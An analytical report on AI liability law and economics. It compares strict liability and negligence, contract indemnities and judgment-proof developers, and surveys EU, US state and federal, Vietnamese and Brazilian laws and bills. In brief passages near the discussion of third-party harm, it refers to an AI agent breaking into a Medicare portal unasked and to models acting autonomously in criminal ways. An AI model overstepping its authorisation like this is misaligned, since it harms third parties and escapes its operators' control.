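Economists usually want liability to fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) start from this idea in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* and examine cases where several parties affect the risk.

Suppose the tool has a 10% chance of causing one $2 million injury, so the expected harm is $200,000. The start-up could remove the risk for $50,000 by testing the tool on more kidney patients. The hospital could remove it for $150,000 by having a second pharmacist check each dose. The developer could retrain its model for $5 million, which would make sense only if many other tools had the same flaw.

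The start-up's test is the cheapest precaution, but making the start-up liable would not give it enough financial reason to run the test. A firm with $300,000 can lose no more than that, so a 10% chance of a lawsuit gives it an expected loss of only $30,000, which is less than the cost of the test. If the developer were liable instead, it would face the full expected loss of $200,000 and could refuse to supply the start-up until it ran the test. In theory, such bargaining leads the party that can take the precaution most cheaply to do so, whoever the law holds liable.

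Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, explain why bargaining between the companies can fail. Negotiating is expensive, and each company knows things the others don't. For example, a developer with thousands of business customers may not know that a particular tool needs testing on kidney patients.

Splitting the liability can also discourage worthwhile precautions. If the test cost $120,000, it would still be worth doing to avoid $200,000 of expected harm. But if the start-up and the hospital each owed half the damages, and both could pay, each would save only $100,000 in expected damages by preventing the injury, so neither would pay for the test.

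Sometimes one company's care is useless without another's. A self-driving car, for example, needs both reliable sensors and reliable software. Buiten and colleagues imagine two companies that can reduce the chance of a €1 million accident from 5% to 3%, but only if both are careful. Carelessness by either one therefore adds €20,000 of expected harm, but a company that owes half the damages saves only €10,000 by being careful.

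Making each company pay the full €1 million would fix the incentive, but the victim would collect twice. A payment of €400,000 from each careless company would be enough, because a 5% chance of paying it has an expected cost of €20,000. The two payments would total €800,000, which is less than the victim's loss. But as Buiten and colleagues admit, a court would rarely know the percentages it needs.

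One view is that both producers and operators should face liability. An operator, such as a hospital using an AI tool, decides when to use the tool, can supervise it and install updates, and benefits from it. Under this view, operators would be strictly liable only in particular sectors or for particular uses. Elsewhere, one option would be to make claims easier to prove.

They also point out that if liability were higher for fully autonomous systems, producers would stop describing their products that way and add long manuals about supervision. The start-up could write that a pharmacist must check every dose, knowing that a busy hospital would not do it, and then blame the hospital.

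### Should the doctor or the developer pay?

Li and colleagues would make developers strictly liable because developers know things about their systems that outsiders can't easily find out, and can usually pay and spread the cost through prices. Both reasons fit the developer in the example much better than the start-up. Li and colleagues would limit this liability to risks that science could predict, which would exclude some of the unexpected behaviour that leads Weil to favour strict liability.

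They would also make "backend operators" strictly liable. These companies provide continuing services that an AI system depends on, such as data or cloud computing. This seems right for a start-up that keeps updating its tool, but harder to justify for a cloud company whose servers worked perfectly while the tool recommended an overdose.

The hospital would normally be liable only if it was at fault. It would be liable without fault if its use of AI could cause severe harm and it had substantial control over the system. Li and colleagues would reduce the hospital's liability as the tool makes more decisions itself, because the hospital then has fewer chances to prevent mistakes. The hospital would still have to maintain and update the tool.

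*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study whether the developer or the user should pay for harm. In the model, a doctor can buy an AI recommendation and then spend time checking whether it is a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false output. The developer can spend money to make the AI more accurate, but the doctor can't see how much it has spent.

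If the doctor is liable, the doctor checks the AI's recommendations whenever checking is worth the effort. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it pays for no injuries and cannot charge more for an improvement that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it does invest in accuracy, but the doctor may follow bad recommendations too readily because someone else will pay for the harm. Doctors still have some reason to check, because they care about their reputations.

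The better rule therefore depends on how accurate the AI already is. When mistakes are common enough for checking to be worthwhile, making the doctor liable can be best. Once the AI is accurate enough that checking isn't worth the time, making the developer liable is always better in the model, because only that rule still encourages improvement. A hospital would presumably reach that point sooner for routine prescriptions than for rare diseases, so no single date for changing the law would suit every use.

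A compromise would make the doctor liable unless they checked the AI's recommendation, in which case the developer would pay. This encourages too much checking, some of it only to shift liability to the developer. It also fails when the AI is very accurate, because doctors stop checking and the developer again owes nothing. A court would also need good evidence that the doctor had checked the recommendation and not just clicked a box.

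De Chiara and colleagues have no data on real hospitals, and their model leaves out the company in the middle. But the model suggests an alternative to moving liability. If everyone could see how accurate the AI was, making the doctor liable would also produce the right level of investment, because customers would pay for accuracy. Reliable public testing could therefore achieve some of what developer liability would.

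### One defendant for a catastrophe

Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that the developer alone be liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. The proposal would not cover the dialysis patient's case, but it might apply if a flaw in the underlying model made hundreds of hospital tools recommend overdoses on the same night.

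Channelling liability to the developer makes more sense in that case. Thousands of victims would have one company to sue, and insurers could cover the accident under one policy instead of every start-up and hospital buying its own. The developer is also the only party likely to know about a flaw that many tools share. But hospitals would lose a financial reason to check doses, so a regulator would have to make sure they did.

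Trout bases the proposal on nuclear liability law, but the comparison is awkward because that law places liability on the company that runs the plant and protects the companies that designed and supplied the reactor. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric, owed the compensation, and General Electric, which had designed the early reactors, did not.

An AI developer that runs its model on its own computers resembles both the company that supplied the nuclear reactor and Tokyo Electric, which operated it. If a hospital runs its own copy of the model, the hospital is more like Tokyo Electric, and following the nuclear example would make it liable for a catastrophic loss it could never pay. The better argument for holding the developer liable is that it knows more and has more money.

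### When someone misuses the model

Now suppose the tool works properly, but a hospital technician uses it to write false prescriptions for opioids, which he sells. He alters the patient's record to hide the theft. A nurse relies on that record and gives the patient the wrong drug, which causes the same $2 million injury.

The technician should pay but can't. The hospital could have prevented the theft most cheaply by restricting who could write prescriptions and reviewing the tool's logs. The developer could have done very little to prevent it, because the requests looked like ordinary hospital work. Yet if developers were strictly liable for all misuse, this developer would owe $2 million.

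Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that the developer should pay just because its model taught programming well. American courts limit even negligence claims in similar situations. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have valid driving licences.

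Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about changes to a model. In this example, a university carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. Otherwise developers would hesitate to share models for valuable work. They would also struggle to insure themselves, because nobody can foresee everything customers might do with a general-purpose model.

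California's supreme court raised the same worry about insurance in *O'Neil v Crane* (2012), when it refused to hold makers of pumps and valves liable for asbestos in parts that other companies had made.

This is a good argument against making developers pay for every later mistake, but a legislature could write a narrower rule that holds the developer strictly liable only for flaws that were in the model when the developer supplied it. The developer could check whether a flaw was already there by running the patient's case through the original model many times. If the original usually gave the right diagnosis and the university's version did not, the fine-tuning probably caused the error. For the overdose, the same test might show that the original model was already inventing medical guidance.

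The university is also a convenient choice of defendant because it can probably pay. If a start-up with $300,000 made the same mistake and the developer were not liable, the patient would bear most of the loss. That may still be the right result if the developer did nothing wrong, but the drawback is easy to miss when the defendant is a university.

Ramakrishnan thinks developers should sometimes be liable, and rejects the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng's argument that only specific applications of a model should create liability. Under negligence law, a court could still hold a developer liable for supplying a dangerous model to a customer it had good reason to distrust.

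Limiting strict liability to exceptionally dangerous capabilities would deal with both examples, because the rule would not cover teaching programming or diagnosing disease. It would also not cover the overdose or the forged prescriptions.

The narrower rule works better if the technician uses the hospital's access to the model to design a pathogen. The hospital bought a tool for recommending doses and may not know that the model can do this. The developer is best placed to prevent the harm because it can test for the ability, train the model to refuse, monitor requests and cut off access, and it would be strictly liable.

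Ramakrishnan objects that releasing a dangerous capability may become easier to justify once many other models have it. This objection is more plausible for finding software flaws than for designing pathogens.

### When the weights are open

If the developer had released the model with open weights, the start-up could have downloaded it for free, and the developer might not know the start-up existed. The developer would have no contract through which to require a test on kidney patients, no fees to cover the risk, and no way to correct the copy running on the hospital's computers.

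Making the developer liable for the overdose would then do much less to prevent it. The developer could publish warnings and improve the model before release, but beyond that it could mainly choose whether to release the weights at all. Withholding them would stop outside researchers from studying the model's internals and could leave more power with a few large companies. For ordinary injuries like this one, it makes more sense to hold the start-up and the hospital liable, with the hospital covering what the start-up cannot pay.

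Deliberate misuse of a dangerous capability is different because someone who downloads the weights can remove the model's safeguards and run it privately, with no hospital or start-up involved. The developer may be the last company able to prevent the harm, by not releasing the weights. If the developer is not liable, the victims can claim only from the attacker, who probably can't pay.

Ramakrishnan describes structured release, a middle option between releasing the weights to everyone and keeping them secret. Trusted researchers and companies receive the weights, while the public uses the model through the developer's own service. Strict liability for dangerous capabilities would make this option more attractive. A developer that kept its weights closed would have to protect them from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards as easily as someone who downloaded open weights.

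### How contracts move the loss

Contracts can change which company ultimately bears a loss. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses. A liability cap limits what one company can claim from the other, often to the fees paid over the past year. Suppose the start-up buys access to the model for $40,000 a year, accepts a cap at that amount, and agrees to indemnify the developer against claims involving its tool.

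The patient never agreed to either clause, so neither affects her. If the law channels liability to the developer, she collects $2 million from it. The developer then uses the indemnity to take the start-up's $300,000, which bankrupts the start-up, and pays the remaining $1.7 million.

If the law instead makes only the hospital liable, the hospital pays her and can recover money only through its contract with the start-up. It can recover at most $340,000, which is the start-up's own $300,000 plus the $40,000 that the start-up could claim from the developer. The developer therefore loses at most $40,000, although its model invented the guidance.

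A small firm may accept such terms because only a few companies sell the most capable models and it has little power to negotiate. It also knows that it can't lose more than it owns, so it can promise to cover a $2 million claim with no real prospect of paying it. A developer has reason to worry about the firm's inability to pay only if patients can also sue the developer.

Contracts can also move losses to the larger company. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing infringement, because it will have to pay if it fails. A promise to cover patients' injuries could be much more expensive.

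Channelling does not by itself stop a company from passing its losses on. The main nuclear treaties let a plant's operator recover from a supplier if a written contract expressly allows it. A legislature that wanted AI developers to bear the loss would therefore also have to restrict indemnities. A complete ban, though, would remove a useful incentive for the start-up to test its tool. The law could instead let the developer recover only from a firm that had been careless, and only up to the limit of that firm's insurance.

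This depends on small firms being able to buy insurance. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, though others see a chance to fill the gap. Trout now works for one of the new companies in this market. If the start-up could not get insurance, the developer might refuse to supply it, and the hospital would have to buy its dosing tool from a larger company or go without.

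## What do the new and proposed AI liability laws require?

The most important new liability law for AI is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive. It makes software companies strictly liable for injuries caused by defects in products they place on the market after 9 December 2026.

The main American proposals are still bills and drafts, and they conflict. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for disasters that kill 100 or more people. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would protect most developers from liability for disasters of the same size.

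Two other bills, the AI LEAD Act in the US Senate and New Jersey's A5607 on chatbots, build on product liability.

| Law or proposal | Who is liable | Standard | Threshold of harm | Main defences | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers; sometimes importers and sellers | Strict, if the product is defective | None | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time; the defect arose after the product left the maker's control | Law, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
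| Vietnam's AI law | Deployers of high-risk systems | Strict | None | The victim caused the harm deliberately; force majeure | In force since March 2026 |
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Strict, with no need for a defect | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | None listed | Model bill, published July 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers in some cases | Product liability, usually requiring a defect | None | For a design claim, no reasonable alternative existed | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
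| New Jersey A5607 | Anyone who makes a chatbot available | Strict, for any injury to a user | None | Unclear whether existing defences survive | In an Assembly committee since October 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers, only if they fail the conditions for protection | Intent or recklessness | Protection starts at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report | Stalled since May 2026 |

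### Defective software in Europe

The directive replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, which settles for Europe a question that still divides American courts. It also drops the old law's €500 minimum for property damage and its option for member states to cap a manufacturer's total liability.

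A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider how people could foreseeably use it and how its ability to keep learning might affect its safety. A company that still controls a product after selling it, for example through updates, is also liable for defects that arise later, including those caused by its failure to supply a safety update. A developer running a model on its own servers could therefore not escape liability for a later defect by showing that the model was safe when released.

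The dialysis patient, whose hospital used an AI tool that recommended ten times the safe dose, could claim from the start-up that made the tool. The directive also covers component makers, so if a defect in the underlying model had made the tool defective, she could claim the full amount from the model's developer. This would matter a great deal to her because the start-up had only $300,000. The developer would probably reply that it had warned against using the model to set doses, and that nobody was entitled to expect more. Her claim against the hospital would depend on national law.

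She would have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive helps her in several ways:

- Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
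- If she proves a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
- If technical complexity would still make her case excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The second is close to the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, except that the developer would have to prove that the product was not defective, rather than just that it took reasonable care. A patient harmed by a plausible but wrong diagnosis would probably need the more general rule about complexity, because such an error does not look like an obvious malfunction the way a tenfold overdose does.

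### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to property used only for business. If a defective agent wiped a hospital's servers, an injured patient could claim but the hospital could not. Under a similar law, the Australian government could not have recovered its costs after the Medicare breach.

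Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product takes on liability for it. A volunteer's model would clearly qualify, but courts may have to decide whether a large company is acting commercially when it gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its other services.

The most important defence for frontier AI excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It could cover the unpredictable failures that led Weil to favour strict liability. But the relevant knowledge includes anything known anywhere while the product remained under the manufacturer's control, so a developer could not plead ignorance of a flaw that an outside researcher had published.

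Member states can keep existing exceptions to this defence, or remove it for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the 1985 law. A government that wanted stricter liability for frontier models could therefore try to remove the defence for them without waiting for a new European law.

National governments had two years, until 9 December 2026, to write the directive into their own law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill only in December 2025. If a parliament is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. Victims of the same AI model could therefore temporarily have different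 rights in different countries.

### Why the AI Liability Directive failed

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have affected the AI's output, the court would have presumed a causal link between the two. Someone wrongly refused a job by a careless employer's AI could have used these rules, but has no claim under product liability law.

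The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Industry groups and several governments had argued that the revised product liability rules and the EU's AI Act made the proposal unnecessary. Some critics suspected American pressure because US Vice-President JD Vance warned a Paris summit against excessive AI regulation on the day of the announcement, but negotiations had stalled long before then. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament leading work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

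Some critics thought the proposal was too weak. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. In a 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini argued that the withdrawn proposal would have left victims with the expense of proving fault, and he recommended strict liability for high-risk systems instead.

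His criticism is persuasive for serious physical injuries, where the main difficulty is finding out what a developer did wrong. The withdrawal matters more for discrimination and financial loss. The revised Product Liability Directive does not prevent a member state from adopting strict liability on grounds other than a defect, so a country could still act on its own to adopt Bertolini's idea.

### Vietnam and Brazil

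Vietnam has adopted a version of it. Under a law in force since March 2026, the deployer of a high-risk AI system must compensate an injured person even if it managed and used the system correctly. The deployer can then recover the money from the developer or supplier if their contract provides for it. A Vietnamese hospital could therefore have to compensate the dialysis patient in full, and a developer with enough bargaining power could refuse to sign a contract that made it share the cost.

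An early version of Brazil's AI bill would have made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 relies mainly on existing law instead. Consumers would use the consumer code, which already imposes strict liability for defective products and services, and other victims would use the civil code. South Korea's main AI law, in force since January 2026, regulates AI companies but doesn't create a new right to compensation.

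### Strict liability for disasters

The ARCH Act would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous, a question American judges seem unlikely to settle soon. Judges would not have to weigh the six factors, and the popularity of chatbots would make no difference. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) supports this on the grounds that victims cannot prove what happened inside a few companies' laboratories.

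A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. California has had a narrower version of this rule since January 2026, which bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

The bill's computing threshold applies to companies rather than to individual models. The bill covers a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and controls a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm, so one of that company's smaller models could fall under the bill. A newcomer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would not be covered, and this gap will widen as training becomes more efficient. The threshold figure is in brackets in the text, so each state could choose its own.

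The capability test should be easier to apply in court than Ramakrishnan's objection to drawing such lines suggests, because if a model has caused 100 deaths, it was clearly capable of causing them. The test is harder for a developer or insurer to apply before release.

The threshold of harm creates other difficulties because it counts separate deaths, as long as one developer's models cause at least 100 in 12 months. If a chatbot's medical advice killed 120 people in separate conversations over a year, the developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, but if it killed 90, their families would have to rely on negligence or product liability. The first family to sue would probably not know whether the total had reached 100, and would need evidence about dozens of strangers' deaths to find out. A rule for disasters could also cover the ordinary risks of any product with hundreds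 of millions of users.

The ARCH Act does not make clear whether developers are liable when someone misuses their models. The bill contains no defence for the acts of third parties, and the Future of Life Institute cites help with a bioweapon as an example of the harm it has in mind. But the model must have "caused" the harm, and the bill does not define causation. A developer whose model helped a terrorist would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. Illinois's SB 3444 avoids this problem by covering harm that a model "caused or materially enabled". A legislature adopting the ARCH Act would do well to borrow those words.

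The bill would make developers of open-weight models strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable disasters within five years of release, including those involving modified versions. The time limit gives developers some certainty, but people could still be running the model after five years. A separate clause would make developers liable for all catastrophic harm from their frontier models, and the bill does not say whether the five-year limit overrides it. The open-weight clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines.

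All the frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable, including the maker of an original model that another company distilled by training a new model on its outputs. The bill would exempt start-ups, hospitals, cloud companies and universities unless they are under common control with a frontier developer, though they could still be liable under other laws. It would also cancel contracts that make these businesses cover the developer's losses. In the hospital example, this would have prevented the developer from using such a contract to take the start-up's last $300,000.

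Besides compensation, a state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit for attacks on critical infrastructure. Penalties fit awkwardly with strict liability because a developer could owe one for an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

The Future of Life Institute also offers a milder model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It has no threshold of harm, but victims would have to prove a defect. Courts would consider how well the developer tested and monitored the model, protected its weights and allowed people to stop it. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's complaint that product liability concentrates on design and misses careless conduct, but it also makes the claim more like one for negligence.

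Under the product liability bill, a developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had changed the model in an unforeseeable way that caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as such a change. The bill would also make developers keep safety records for six years and let a court draw an unfavourable conclusion if the records were missing. This would help in cases of everyday injury, which the ARCH Act does not address unless the injuries add up to a catastrophe.

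### Proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue under it. Part of the bill comes from a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state legislation, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

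Under the federal bill, a claimant would normally prove defective design by showing that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative. The bill text on congress.wiki makes an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs. The main test would be harder for the families suing OpenAI to meet than California's, which can shift the burden of proof to the company. But the bill would leave stronger state protections in place, so the families should keep that advantage.

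The AI LEAD Act deals unusually well with developers that victims cannot sue or collect from. Foreign developers would have to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits before offering their systems in the country. If a developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer could be liable in its place and then try to recover the money. An American business that used a foreign open-weight model would therefore have a reason to test it carefully. If the developer was in court and solvent, the court would dismiss a deployer that had neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it.

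Similar ideas appear in the Trump America AI Act, a draft bill that Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), developers would face claims in negligence, strict liability and warranty, including for financial and reputational harm. The draft would also override some state AI rules. Blackburn had not formally introduced it when the law firm wrote later that month.

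Two newer drafts mainly address harm to people who never chose to use the AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the CLAIM Act in October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by AI agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

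That description fits the Medicare breach well, because nobody had asked the agent to break into the portal. It fits a terrorist's use of a model much less well, because the terrorist intends the result. It also seems to leave out the families of chatbot users. Limiting liability this way is a sensible start if the aim is to protect people who had no say in the risk, but it would leave deliberate misuse to other laws. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators has proposed to go further on misuse, with civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models.

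Congress is very unlikely to pass any of these proposals before its term ends on 3 January 2027, when pending bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) predicted in October that none of the Democratic proposals would pass that year and that even a Democratic Congress would need Republican votes. Democrats take control in January. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out.

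### New Jersey's chatbot bill

New Jersey's A5607 would protect chatbot users but not third parties. A provider would be liable for any injury a user suffers from using its chatbot, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care and had no contract with the user. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) explains that, unlike the state's existing product liability law, the bill does not expressly require proof of a defect. The bill also leaves open whether a provider could still argue that no safer design was feasible.

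The bill would help a family like Adam Raine's by settling whether a chatbot is a product, though causation could still be disputed. But it is much broader than the chatbot laws already in force in California and New York, which cover only "companion" chatbots. It defines a provider as anyone who creates, distributes or otherwise makes a chatbot available, which could include a furniture shop with a customer-service bot on its website. If the bot gave wrong instructions for assembling a bookcase and the bookcase fell on the customer, the shop could owe damages for a model it had no means of testing.

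New Jersey's legislature could fix this by limiting the rule to developers or to companion chatbots, or by requiring a defect. It may still have time to do so. An Assembly committee approved the bill on 19 October 2026, two weeks after its introduction, and sent it to the Appropriations Committee. As of 10 November, it remained there and neither house had passed it. The legislative session runs through 2027, so the bill will not lapse at the end of 2026. If it became law, developers could still challenge it under the First Amendment.

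### The Illinois shield

SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, is based on the view that tort law could do more harm than good after an AI disaster. The bill would shield a developer from liability for a "critical harm" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol, followed that protocol before release, and published a report on its safety tests. A developer could instead agree to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or let a federal agency evaluate its models.

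Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have either helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Ramakrishnan would treat this second kind of behaviour as a malfunction from which a jury could infer negligence, whereas SB 3444 could shield the developer from liability for it.

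OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it would reduce the most serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. The company's Caitlin Niedermeyer also testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework (Quartz, 2026). The shield would have ended once federal law imposed overlapping requirements.

The case for a liability shield is stronger than its critics usually allow. Fear of one enormous verdict could keep useful models off the market, and jurors who know that 100 people died may judge a reasonable decision careless in hindsight. Developers also have a reason not to look too closely for dangers, because documenting one creates evidence for a future lawsuit. Shielding companies from liability in return for publishing test results could make them more open.

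But developers would have to do very little to qualify for this shield. A protocol only has to contain a high-level summary of the developer's testing, risk thresholds and precautions, and the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer could write a weak protocol, follow it and be protected. The developer also would not have to keep following the protocol after release to stay protected, although problems often appear only once millions of people are using a model.

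SB 3444's liability shield would also have covered only the largest harms. A merely careless developer would still have been liable if its model killed 99 people, but could have owed nothing if it killed 100. The Oil Pollution Act and the vaccine compensation scheme also limited companies' liability, but each created an industry-financed fund that victims could claim from. SB 3444 would have provided no such fund for victims of a merely careless developer.

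Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Weil called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible", and the law professor Anat Lior said that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard.

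The bill went back to the Illinois Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. This usually means that a bill has stalled, and this one will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

Illinois instead passed a law that imposes safety, transparency and reporting duties on large developers and requires an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). California made a similar choice in 2025, when legislators dropped liability provisions from its frontier AI law (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

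A liability shield may well return in Washington. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, suggested in an article reproduced on the California State Senate's *In The News* page that the industry could most easily unite behind a federal standard protecting developers from most liability. Such a standard would probably override state law, so it could block the ARCH Act and A5607 even if states had already passed them.

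## What if the damage is more than the developer can pay?

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. It has no financial reason to prevent the part of that harm that exceeds its assets. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion disaster. With no safety programme, the chance of disaster is 2%. A basic programme costing $10 million cuts it to 1%, an advanced one costing $50 million to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million to 0.1%.

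| Spending on safety | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's own expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $4bn | $4bn | $100m |
| $10m | 1% | $2bn | $2.01bn | $60m |
| $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $1.05bn | $75m |
| $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $400m | $205m |

The $200 million programme is best for society. But the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so a 1% chance of disaster costs it $50 million on average, compared with $2 billion for society. The developer therefore picks the $10 million programme, which leaves the risk ten times higher than it should be.

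The developer will also release too many models. For example, it will release a model worth $100 million to it even if the release would cost society $400 million with the best safety programme in place.

A developer that can't pay for all the damage has little reason to limit the size of a disaster. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with two ways to release a model, each with a 1% chance of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. If the developer has less than $1 trillion, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it chooses whichever release is more profitable.

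These examples leave out some things that make real companies more careful. Shareholders would lose the value of future profits as well as the money in the bank, and most managers don't want to kill people. But the gap between $5 billion and $200 billion is too large to assume that good intentions will make up for it.

### Does negligence work better?

Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is a reason to prefer negligence. Under strict liability, a safety programme only makes bankruptcy less likely, whereas a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, even if the disaster happens. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could then tell its leaders that following best practice offers some protection from insolvency.

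Suppose courts treat the $50 million programme as reasonable care. The developer can comply for $50 million, or spend $10 million and accept a 1% chance of losing everything, for an expected total cost of $60 million. Complying is cheaper, so the developer complies, and the risk is half what it would be under strict liability.

If courts require the $200 million programme, which is the right one, the developer will ignore the rule, because spending only $10 million on safety and being held liable costs it $60 million in total. It would spend more on safety if courts required only the $50 million programme, since complying would then cost less than ignoring the rule. On these figures, negligence gives developers a significant incentive to adopt the $50 million programme but not the $200 million one, although Ramakrishnan writes that it does so for both.

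Even that advantage depends on the developer's wealth. If courts require the $50 million safety programme, negligence produces more safety than strict liability only when the developer has between $4 billion and $8 billion. A poorer developer ignores the standard, and a richer one would choose the same programme under strict liability anyway. A developer needs about $30 billion under negligence, and $37.5 billion under strict liability, for the $200 million programme to be worthwhile. The largest technology companies have far more than that, but they could also cause disasters costing far more than $200 billion.

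Economists dispute whether negligence has a general advantage. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article with almost the same title as Shavell's, concludes that strict liability produces more care when care costs money. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell explained that money spent on care is no longer available to pay victims, which makes care cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt. But he thought this mattered less when accidents were unlikely. In the example, spending $200 million on safety leaves the developer with $200 million less to pay victims, but this lowers its expected losses by only $200,000. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, finds that negligence can do better than strict liability, worse, or equally well.

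Victims also fare worse under a negligence rule. After a $200 billion disaster, a strictly liable developer would pay them $5 billion, or 2.5% of their losses, while a developer liable only for negligence would pay nothing if it had taken reasonable care.

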